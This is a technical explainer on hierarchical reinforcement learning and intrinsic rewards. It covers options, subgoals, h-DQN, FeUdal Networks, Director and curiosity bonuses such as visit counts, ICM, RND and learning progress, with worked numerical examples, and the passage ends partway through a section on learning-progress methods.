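# Hierarchical reinforcement learning with intrinsic rewards: how agents learn long-horizon skills, and how it fails

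## Reinforcement learning, sparse rewards and intrinsic rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the work between a high-level policy, which chooses a skill or subgoal that may take many steps to complete, and low-level policies, which carry it out. An agent computes intrinsic rewards from its own experience, such as how unfamiliar a situation is, rather than from success at the task. Researchers have combined the two since at least 2004, hoping that an agent can learn useful skills before anyone rewards it for using them, then string those skills together in tasks too long to learn one action at a time.

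### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. The agent has to learn a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

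The agent's objective is the expected discounted return, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay after the first:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-1} R_{t+i}.$$

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards, but even at γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps after the next one counts for only about 5% of its value.

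The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Since $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the agent can improve its estimates of both before a run ends. After every step, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the new state.

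An agent learns only about the actions it tries, so it must explore. Yuan illustrates the problem with a gambler choosing among slot machines whose payout rates he doesn't know. If he plays them all equally, he wastes most of his coins, but if he settles early on the one that has paid best so far, he may miss a better one. In ε-greedy exploration, a common compromise, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action.

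Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions led to a delayed reward. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must cross a room to take a cake from a table. If the robot learns at the level of individual joints, it makes hundreds of small movements before reaching the cake, and it is hard to tell which of them mattered. If it already has a skill for getting to the table, it makes only a couple of decisions, so credit is easier to assign.

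### Why random exploration fails on long tasks

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so that chance behaviour rarely meets it. Suppose a task lasts 15 steps, each step offers 4 actions, exactly one of them is right, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it gets all 15 right. A random run succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{15} = \frac{1}{1{,}073{,}741{,}824},$$

or about once in a billion tries. A simulator that plays a thousand runs a second would take around 12 days, on average, to produce the first success. With 20 steps instead of 15 it would take about 35 years.

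Until that first success, the agent learns nothing, because a run that goes wrong at the last step earns the same zero reward as one that goes wrong at the first. Even one success teaches a simple Q-learner little if it always picks the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. The success raises the estimate for the fifteenth decision only, so the next success still needs 14 lucky choices in a row, a 1 in 268 million chance. If every right step earned a reward, random guessing would find each right action in 4 tries on average, and the whole sequence in about 60.

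The example is a worst case, because in most environments more than one sequence of actions leads to the reward and the agent can undo a wrong move. But the exponential growth is general. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) note that if a task needs a precise sequence of N actions, each taken with some fixed probability, the time to the first reward grows as exp(N). Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of rooms full of traps. To get the first key, the player must go down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of making each of these five moves, and an agent that picks actions uniformly at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The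 later rewards are harder to reach. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, they are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

Random actions also rarely take an agent far from where it starts. An agent that steps left or right at random is typically only about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps, since most of its moves cancel out. Aubret and colleagues note that ε-greedy exploration also keeps the agent near its starting point, because its random choices are not consistent over time.

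Salimans and Chen separated the problem of finding a reward from the problem of learning what to do once it has been found. They recorded one human demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge and started the agent near the end of it, a single jump from success. As the agent became reliable, they gradually moved the starting point back to the beginning of the game. On a toy version of the problem, this reduced the learning time from exponential to quadratic in the length of the task. On the game itself, the agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore learn a very long sequence of actions if it doesn't have to search for the reward. But the result was fragile, and the average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The method also needs both a demonstration and a simulator that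 can restart from any point.

A designer can instead write intermediate rewards by hand, but this requires knowledge of the task, sometimes as much as solving it would. Aubret and colleagues give the example of navigation, where rewarding an agent for getting closer to the goal requires the length of the shortest path, and computing that length already solves the problem.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

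An extrinsic reward is the reward that defines the task, and it comes from the environment or its designer: 1 for the key, 0 otherwise. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, predictions, skills or subgoals, or from some general judgement of progress, and the task's success test plays no part in it. The usual way to use both is to add them, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) does in setting out the standard formulation:

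$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}.$$

The bonus coefficient β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. With β = 0 the agent is back to the bare task.

The 15-step task shows why this might work. Suppose every right action leads to a state the agent has never seen, and every wrong one ends the run. A bonus for new states then replaces the missing intermediate rewards, and the agent needs on the order of 60 tries instead of a billion. The bonus works in this task because every new state is also a step toward the goal. In a building with a thousand side rooms, the same bonus would send the agent into all of them, even though entering them brings it no closer to the goal.

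If β is too large, the intrinsic reward can outweigh the task reward. For example, with β = 0.1 and an intrinsic reward that averages 0.5 per step, a 200-step run collects a bonus of 10 before discounting, which is ten times the task reward if the task gives a reward of 1 for success. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that practitioners typically fix β and tune it by hand, although the right balance may vary between tasks, stages of training and even states.

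### Where the distinction came from

The terms come from psychology. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces "intrinsically motivated" to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without a reward. Clark Hull's theory, dominant at the time, had trouble explaining this because it held that all behaviour serves primary drives such as hunger and thirst, or things the animal has learned to associate with them. Hungry rats would also explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Learned association didn't explain this well either, because animals stop valuing a stimulus that merely predicts food once food no longer follows it, but they continue to value the opportunity to explore without any such pairing. Robert White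 argued in 1959 that such behaviour builds competence, and Daniel Berlyne in 1960 named novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity as its causes.

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced intrinsic reward to reinforcement learning in 1991, in work on curiosity and boredom in neural controllers that build a model of their world. Singh and colleagues credit him with the approach that most later work follows, which is to define a special reward function and use a standard learning algorithm to maximize it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004) combined intrinsic reward with hierarchical learning. In their approach, a surprising event prompts the agent to learn a reusable skill for causing that event.

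In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek distinguish a machine's intrinsic and extrinsic rewards by purpose. An extrinsic reward function is specific to one problem, while an intrinsic one should help with a wide class of problems. They argue that location can't separate the two kinds. In the textbook formalism, a "critic" in the environment supplies all reward, and "environment" means everything outside the decision-maker. For an animal, that includes the parts of the brain that turn blood sugar, or a pat on the head, into a reward signal. If we divide the environment into external and internal parts, the critic belongs in the internal part, so by location all reward is intrinsic.

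Singh and colleagues later doubted that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. They searched for the reward functions that would make a learning agent most successful by a separate measure of fitness, and found that both kinds of reward could emerge from the same search. They concluded that no computational feature strictly separates the two, and that rewards instead lie on a continuum of how directly the rewarded behaviour serves success. In practice, a reward counts as extrinsic if its reward function includes the task's success condition. Some cases are borderline, such as a reward for reaching a subgoal that somebody chose with the task in mind.

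Barto and Şimşek's experimental results were less encouraging than their argument. Their agent acted in a "playroom", a 5×5 grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The extrinsic reward came only when the monkey cried out, which took a sequence of 14 actions in the full version. They compared three agents: one limited to primitive actions, one that also learned skills, and one that learned skills and received an intrinsic reward for prediction errors. Learning skills clearly helped. In a simplified playroom, averaged over 50 repetitions, the intrinsic reward added very little, and the agent did worse as the reward's weight increased. A second version, which rewarded improvement in the agent's model of its skill, helped early in learning but distracted the agent later.

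They thought the problem was that the agent kept valuing certain actions long after the intrinsic reward for them had gone. They also objected that a single task is the wrong test, because a stock of skills should help with many later tasks. That objection is fair, but the experiment did not include those later tasks. It does show, in one very small world, that hierarchy and intrinsic reward are separate ingredients, and that a gain from hierarchy is not evidence that intrinsic reward helps.

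### Entropy and mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards are defined using information theory, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) classifies the whole field by information-theoretic objectives. Two quantities appear most often in these rewards.

The entropy of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

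$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and one that always lands heads has 0.

The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowledge of Y reduces uncertainty about X:

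$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Let X be a fair coin toss and let Y be the state of a lamp. If the lamp lights exactly when the coin lands heads, a look at the lamp settles the question: nothing remains uncertain, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the lamp goes on and off independently of the coin, the full bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. If the lamp matches the coin 90% of the time, the value is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The quantity is symmetric, so the coin carries as much information about the lamp as the lamp does about the coin.

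The same measure applies if the coin is replaced by an agent's choice between two equally likely actions, and the lamp by the state that follows. It is one bit if the choice fully determines which of two states comes next, and zero if the choice makes no difference. Rewards for control over the future and rewards for distinguishable skills both build on this measure.

Entropy and mutual information can differ greatly as rewards. Every toss of a fair coin gives one bit of surprise, but after the first few hundred tosses there is hardly anything left to learn about the coin. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can keep a display of random labels running. The agent already knows the labels' probabilities, yet a reward for surprise favours leaving the display on indefinitely. Given a long enough horizon, a bonus for rarely seen observations also favours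 the display over inspecting the world.

The name of an intrinsic reward ("curiosity", "empowerment", "diversity") is a poor guide to its effects. To predict them, one has to check exactly what the formula rewards and what useless behaviour could satisfy it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and may bias the policy away from the best solution of the original task if the added reward persists. A hierarchical agent often has several intrinsic rewards at different levels, and rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone may not do so when the agent optimises them together.

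## Hierarchy: skills, subgoals and two levels of control

Researchers often call the high-level policy the manager and the low-level policy the worker. They divide the work between these policies in two main ways. In the first, the manager picks from a list of skills, each with its own policy. In the second, the manager picks a state, and a single worker tries to reach it.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills their standard formal definition. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where

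- $I$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option;
- $\pi$, the option's policy, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
- $\beta$, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches.

An option for opening a door has a policy that reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. Its termination condition ends the option once the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. The policy chooses each action based on the current state rather than following a fixed series of movements. A primitive action is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so the manager can choose between skills and single actions in the same way. If $\beta$ depends only on the current state, an option can't time out, and a skill that gets stuck may run forever.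 Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose policy and termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the option started.

Suppose option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps and ends in state $s'$. The agent adds up the discounted rewards it received on the way,

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k,$$

and then updates its estimate of the option's value:

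$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right].$$

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. This is ordinary Q-learning except for the exponent $k$, which discounts the value of the final state according to how many steps the option takes. Without it, a 50-step route to a state would be valued the same as a 5-step route. With γ = 0.99, an option that runs for 10 steps without reward and ends in a state worth 1 has a target value of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If the old estimate was 0 and α is 0.5, the new one is 0.452, so a single update propagates value back ten steps.

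Sutton and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms with hallways between them, where a third of all moves go in the wrong direction. They wrote two options by hand for each room, one for each hallway out of it. When their planning algorithm used only single moves, correct values spread by one cell per pass. With the hallway options, the algorithm had a complete optimal policy after two passes.

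The goal in that test was a hallway, which suited the options. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could never fully solve the task. A learning agent that had only those options reached the goal sooner at first but did worse in the long run than agents that could also make single moves (primitive actions), because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between hallways. Replacing the primitive actions with options can lower the best achievable return, while adding options to them leaves it unchanged.

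### Subgoals

The other formulation goes back to the "feudal" reinforcement learning of Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in the early 1990s, in which managers set tasks for workers and reward the workers for completing them. In its modern form, the manager outputs a goal $g$, and the worker's policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ takes that goal as an extra input. The goal usually expires when the worker reaches it or after a fixed number of steps.

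The two formulations overlap. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, treats a goal as one way of labelling an option. Once $g$ is fixed, the worker's policy and its stopping rule together form an option. In practice, the formulations differ in what the agent can share between skills. If eight options have eight separate policies, a ninth has to be learned from scratch. A goal-conditioned worker has one policy, so what it learns on the way to one corner of a room can help it reach a spot nearby, even one it has never had as a goal. But the manager then has to choose from a huge space of goals, many of which may be unreachable or pointless.

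### A 500-step task in 50 decisions

In a task that lasts 500 steps and gives a single reward at the end, a flat agent makes 500 decisions, while a manager that sets a new subgoal every 10 steps makes 50.

This makes credit assignment easier. A simple Q-learner carries value back one decision per success, so even if it repeats the same successful path, the flat agent needs 500 successes before its first action gets any credit, while the manager needs 50. The hierarchy doesn't remove the discount, though. With γ = 0.99 and the update above, the final reward is worth about 0.007 at the start of the task for both agents. To raise that value for the manager, a designer has to give it a separate discount factor. At 0.999, the reward is worth about 0.61.

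Hierarchy can also shorten the search. With 4 actions per step, a flat agent has 4⁵⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible action sequences over 500 steps. A manager that picks one of 4 subgoals every 10 steps has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. But there are only about a million (4¹⁰) ways to act for 10 steps, so a manager with more subgoals than that has more sequences to search than the flat agent. Keeping to one direction for several steps also helps the agent explore. A random walk of 500 single steps typically ends about 22 steps from its start, while one that keeps each random direction for 10 steps typically ends about 71 steps away.

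All of this assumes that the worker can already reach the subgoals the manager sets. The worker still has to take 500 actions, and it has to learn how to choose them. Rewarding it only for reaching a subgoal exactly creates a smaller sparse-reward problem, so many designs reward it for getting closer. The worker also has to be very reliable. If the task requires reaching all 50 subgoals in a row, a worker that reaches each one 99% of the time completes the task 61% of the time, and lowering the success rate per subgoal to 95% reduces that to 8%. A manager that can detect a miss and set the same subgoal again would do better, as long as the delay doesn't cause the task to fail.

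### Claimed benefits and costs

Klissarov and colleagues claim three main benefits for hierarchy: better exploration, easier credit assignment, and transfer, meaning that a skill learned in one task can be used in another. They add that hierarchy helps with planning, because a model that predicts the outcome of a whole skill needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time, so fewer errors build up. Hierarchy may also make an agent easier to understand, because a person can follow "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" much more easily than a list of forces at a robot's joints.

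These benefits depend on how well the hierarchy matches the task. A poor match can slow learning or lead to a worse final policy. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the motor control, but if a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the fixed skill may fail where a policy over single actions could have found the movement. Sutton and colleagues warned in 1999 that multi-step options can also make planning require more computation "if used indiscriminately".

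Discovering a hierarchy can also take more data and computation than solving the task with a flat agent, according to Klissarov and colleagues. Discovery is worthwhile if the agent will reuse the skills in many tasks, or if it can get part of the hierarchy from existing data or models. This supports Barto and Şimşek's objection that a single task is the wrong test of a set of skills. Anyone with only one task to solve therefore needs a good reason to use a learned hierarchy.

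### Where intrinsic reward enters

An intrinsic reward can enter a hierarchy in three places, and researchers use the phrase "intrinsic motivation" for all of them.

The worker can receive a reward for reaching the manager's subgoal, for example 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The worker can learn from this reward long before the agent first completes the task.

The manager can receive an exploration bonus on top of the task reward, to encourage it to send the worker to unfamiliar places. Its reward is again $r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$, but computed over the longer period that each of its decisions covers.

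An intrinsic reward can also define the skills, before there is any task or manager. For instance, a designer might reward each policy in a set for reaching states that distinguish it from the others, then keep the resulting policies as the agent's skills.

Subgoal reward and curiosity are both intrinsic, but subgoal reward doesn't fade with repetition. If the manager sets the same ladder as the subgoal a thousand times, the worker gets as much reward for the thousandth arrival as for the first, whereas a novelty bonus for the ladder would have almost vanished by then. A worker with only a subgoal reward has no incentive to seek out new states, so the agent explores only as far as the manager sends it. The subgoal reward also doesn't depend on whether the subgoal is useful. If the manager keeps choosing the state the worker is already in, the worker gets full reward while the agent makes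 no progress.

### Four hierarchical agents, 2004 to 2022

The main change over these two decades was in where the subgoals came from. In the 2004 playroom experiment, Singh and colleagues chose by hand which events were worth a skill: changes in light and changes in sound. The first time such an event occurred, the agent created an option for causing it, along with a model that predicted the option's outcome. The intrinsic reward for an event was

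$$r_{\text{int}} = \tau\left[1 - P(s' \mid s)\right],$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the option's model gave to the state in which the event occurred, and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, an event to which the model gave a 10% chance earns 0.9, and one to which it gave a 95% chance earns 0.05. The agent therefore kept causing an event until it could predict it, and then moved on. This is a curiosity reward, and it affected only the top-level choice of what to do. Each option learned from a separate value attached to its own event.

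The hardest event was the toy monkey's cry, which occurred only when the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. The blocks that controlled the music all looked grey in the dark, so the agent had to turn the light on, start the music, turn the light off and kick the ball into the bell. It learned to cause the simple events first, then learned the complex ones quickly because it could use the simple skills as steps. When the cry also earned an extrinsic reward, the agent with intrinsic reward clearly outperformed one with extrinsic reward alone, averaged over 100 repetitions. But Singh and colleagues presented intrinsic reward as the way the agent built its skills, so the result doesn't show how much the reward and the skills each contributed. Barto and Şimşek's three-way comparison in a simplified playroom indicated that most of the gain came from the skills.

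Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same division of labour to Atari games with h-DQN, an agent with two deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate action values). The manager's network maximizes the game score, and the worker's network maximizes a reward for reaching the goal the manager chose. Neither level has a curiosity bonus. Each goal stays in place until the worker reaches it or the episode ends.

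They first tested the design, without neural networks, on a chain of six states. The agent starts in the second state and earns 1 if it visits the sixth before returning to the first, and 0.01 otherwise. Half the time, an attempt to move right takes the agent left instead. Ordinary Q-learning ended up earning only 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which could choose any state as a goal, averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to move right reaches the sixth state only one time in five.

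In Montezuma's Revenge, the goals were objects on the screen, such as the ladders, the key and the doors. The manager first picked goals at random for about 2.3 million steps while the worker learned to reach some of them. Both levels then trained together for another 2 million steps. Joint training can be unstable when both levels keep changing, and training the worker first means it changes less during this phase. By the end, h-DQN scored around 400 points per episode, 100 for the key and 300 for opening a door. The standard deep Q-network scored 0, and the best earlier system of this type averaged 4.16.

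That was a large improvement, but Kulkarni and colleagues had built a custom object detector to supply the candidate goals. The key was on the list from the start, so the agent never had to discover that keys might matter. It had to learn how to reach each object and in which order to visit them. The result shows that a manager with a short list of sensible subgoals can get through a room that random exploration cannot, but not how an agent would get such a list in a game that nobody has analysed beforehand. Kulkarni and colleagues named automatic object discovery as a missing piece, along with short-term memory and the ability to interrupt an option.

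Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent learn its own goals. FeUdal Networks, or FuN, turns each screen into a vector $s_t$, and the manager outputs a direction $g_t$ in the space of these vectors. The worker's intrinsic reward measures whether the state has moved in the directions the manager asked for over the last $c$ steps, with $c = 10$:

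$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right).$$

The cosine is 1 if the change points in the direction the manager set, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In two dimensions, if the manager sets the direction (1, 0) and the state changes by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A change of (0.03, 0.04) also scores 0.6, because the formula ignores distance. Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary location, and because one direction can be useful in many places. One of their examples is "swim up for air" in the submarine game Seaquest.

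The manager learns from the game score alone. When a stretch of play turns out better than expected, the update shifts the manager's goal towards the direction the state actually moved. The worker's learning signal is kept from reaching the manager, because the goals would then become internal variables with no meaning as directions. The worker also receives the task reward, so it maximizes the extrinsic return plus α times the intrinsic return, where α is a weight between 0 and 1.

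On Montezuma's Revenge, FuN solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. The flat comparison agent, which used an LSTM (a neural network with memory), needed more than 300 million steps to solve the first room, then stayed at 400 points until about 900 million steps. On Frostbite, the best FuN agent beat all the others by a factor of 7. The flat agent did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. On Seaquest and Breakout, it did best with a heavier discount on later rewards, which suggests that those games don't require long-term credit assignment.

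It is harder to say how much of FuN's success came from the hierarchy. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) say that FuN showed no clear benefit over the LSTM, and that giving the worker the task reward calls the manager's value into question. The first criticism seems too harsh for Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite. The second is fair, because a worker that sees the score could learn much of the game by itself. FuN's own ablations, which removed one component at a time, gave mixed results. A worker with only the subgoal reward did worse than the full agent but better than several other variants, so the manager's goals carried useful information. But cutting the manager's horizon from 10 steps to 1 reduced performance less than the other ablations did, which weakens the case that a manager helps mainly by looking further ahead.

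The best evidence that the division of labour between manager and worker is reusable came from a transfer test. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained FuN with every action repeated four times, as is usual on Atari, then continued training without the repeats after adjusting the settings that depend on time. The transferred agent beat both a transferred LSTM and agents trained from scratch. The manager's learned goal-setting remained useful when the worker's actions changed.

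The agent that Hafner and colleagues built, called Director, makes a cleaner separation: its worker never sees the task reward. Director first learns a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a vector of 1,024 numbers and predicts how that vector will change. Every 8 steps the manager picks a goal, which is a vector of the same kind, and the worker tries to make the current state match it. Both levels learn from sequences that the world model imagines. The worker's reward is

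$$r_{\text{goal}} = \frac{g \cdot s'}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert s'\rVert).$$

If $g$ and $s'$ have the same direction and length, the reward is 1. If $s'$ has the same direction but is half as long, the reward is 0.5, whereas a plain cosine would still give 1. The worker therefore has to match the goal's length as well as its direction.

Choosing 1,024 numbers directly would be too hard for the manager in sparse tasks, so a second network, the goal autoencoder, compresses each state into 8 symbols with 8 possible values each, then reconstructs the state from them. The squared error between a state and its reconstruction also serves as the exploration bonus. Because the network is trained on the agent's past experience, it reconstructs familiar states well, so a large error suggests that a state is new. The manager maximizes the task reward with weight 1.0 and this bonus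 with weight 0.1, after normalizing both. Hafner and colleagues thought the manager needed a bonus because the worker might otherwise tend towards the familiar states it has practised most.

In one test, Director controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes of four sizes. Its only inputs were first-person camera images and readings from the robot's body. It was rewarded only while the robot touched the target object, and each episode lasted 3,000 steps, or 375 manager decisions. Earlier hierarchical agents such as HIRO received the robot's coordinates and a distance-based reward. Director learned to reach the target in all four mazes, while Dreamer, a flat agent with the same kind of world model, succeeded only in the smallest. In a second test, Pin Pad, the agent steps on coloured pads and earns a reward only when it has activated all of them in the right order. Director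 found the order with three, four, five and six pads. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with its own exploration bonus, struggled with five and failed completely with six.

Director's success on Pin Pad presumably comes from pursuing a goal consistently, and from codes that share symbols leading to similar goals, which lets the manager generalize between them. It can't come from having fewer options, because the manager has 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible goal codes, while four moves over 8 steps allow only 65,536 action sequences. The comparison with Plan2Explore was also not entirely clean, since the two agents compute their exploration bonuses differently.

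In an ablation, Hafner and colleagues tested more directly where to put the intrinsic reward by giving the exploration bonus to the manager, the worker, both, or neither. In the robot maze, the agent needed the manager's bonus, which influenced where the robot went, to succeed. Adding a bonus for the worker made performance worse because the legs moved too chaotically. On standard benchmarks with short horizons, the agent didn't need the bonus at all.

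Director also learned a wide range of ordinary tasks, including Atari games, with a worker that received no task reward. When the worker received the task reward as well, Director matched Dreamer's performance. Because the world model can turn goals back into images, Hafner and colleagues could inspect the manager's goals. In the robot maze, the manager chose landmarks on the way to the target, and it needed fewer of them as the worker improved. In Pong, the manager set a screen with a higher score as the goal, and the worker chose the moves to reach it.

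## Curiosity: rewards for novelty and surprise

The exploration bonus that Director's manager needed in the robot maze is a form of curiosity, a term researchers use for several quantities. A designer can reward an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, failing to predict what happens next, seeing something for which one network hasn't yet learned to imitate another's output, or improving its predictions. In a world without randomness, these rewards mostly favour the same places, because an agent predicts unfamiliar places badly and learns quickly there. They favour different places when part of the world will always be unpredictable.

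### Visit counts

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has reached a state:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s')}},$$

where $N(s')$ is the number of visits to the new state $s'$, including the current one. The first visit earns 1, the hundredth earns 0.1 and the ten-thousandth earns 0.01. The update consists of adding 1 to the count, so the second visit earns 0.71. Some researchers use $1/N$ instead, which falls much faster: the ten-thousandth visit earns 0.0001.

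Counting only works if states recur. A camera image almost never repeats pixel for pixel, so nearly every image would have a count of 1 and earn the full bonus. Pseudo-counts, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, address this with a model of how common each kind of image is. An image that resembles earlier ones gets a positive count even if the agent has never seen it. Another approach is to group images and count how many fall in each group. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) uses one such method, SimHash. A network turns each image into a vector, and the agent multiplies the vector by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. These signs form a code, and the agent counts visits to each code. With 16 signs there are 65,536 possible codes. The bonus depends on which images share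 a code, and two images that differ only in whether a door is open may well share one.

### Prediction error

In 1991, Schmidhuber rewarded an agent for its world model's error, measured as the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. When the states are images, this distance depends mostly on pixels, many of which have nothing to do with the agent.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, measures the error in a learned summary of the image. It has three networks. An embedding network turns a state $s$ into a vector $\phi(s)$. An inverse model looks at $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$ and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model $f$ takes $\phi(s_t)$ and the action and predicts $\phi(s_{t+1})$. The embedding network learns from the inverse model's mistakes, so it tends to keep the features that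 reveal the agent's actions and to drop things like passing clouds. The reward is the forward model's squared error:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \left\lVert f(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the embedding is a single number, the forward model predicts 0.2, and the true value is 1.0. The reward is 0.8², or 0.64. If the next training step moves the prediction halfway to the truth, to 0.6, the reward for the same transition falls to 0.16.

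### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the question of what happens next with one that has a fixed answer. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues start with a target network $f$ whose weights are random and never change. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent has seen. The reward is the remaining difference:

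$$r_{\text{int}} = \left\lVert \hat f(s') - f(s') \right\rVert^2.$$

A neural network makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error in predicting the target's outputs suggests an unfamiliar screen, even though the outputs themselves have no meaning. If the target outputs (0.3, −0.8) for some screen and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2), the reward is the sum of the squared differences, 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. A training step that halves both differences reduces the reward to 0.10.

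Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit, then measured its error on new examples of that digit. The error fell steadily as they added training examples of the digit, much as a bonus based on visit counts would fall with more visits. Director's bonus relies on the same effect.

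### Learning progress and disagreement

Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, define the one-step version as the drop in error on the latest transition:

$$r_{\text{int}} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}},$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ is the model's prediction error before it trains on the transition, and $e_{\text{after}}$ is its error on the same transition afterwards. In the ICM example above, the error falls from 0.64 to 0.16, so the agent earns 0.48.

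A model's improvement on the transition it has just trained on can overstate what it has learned. Suppose a model predicts a coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, and moves its prediction 10% of the way towards each result. It predicts 0.5, the coin comes up 1, and the prediction moves to 0.55. The squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, even though the average squared error on a fresh toss rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2525. In this example the measured progress is always 19% of the squared error, so it would rank situations exactly as prediction error does. Bhaskara and Wang expect the one-step reward to be smaller for noise than for learnable transitions. They call it a noisy estimate, but as the coin example shows, it can also be biased.

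Two recent methods try to fix this. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du train a separate network $g$ to predict how large the previous version of the world model's error would have been, and compare that with the current version's error on a transition it hasn't trained on yet. They call the method Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). Its reward is

$$r_{\text{int}} = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_t,$$

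where $o_t$ is the observation, MSE is the current model's mean squared error, and $g$ is also on a logarithmic scale. If the old error was typically 0.04 and the new one is 0.01, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A fall from 4 to 1 would earn the same. The agent retrains both networks at regular intervals, and if neither version can predict a transition, the reward averages zero.

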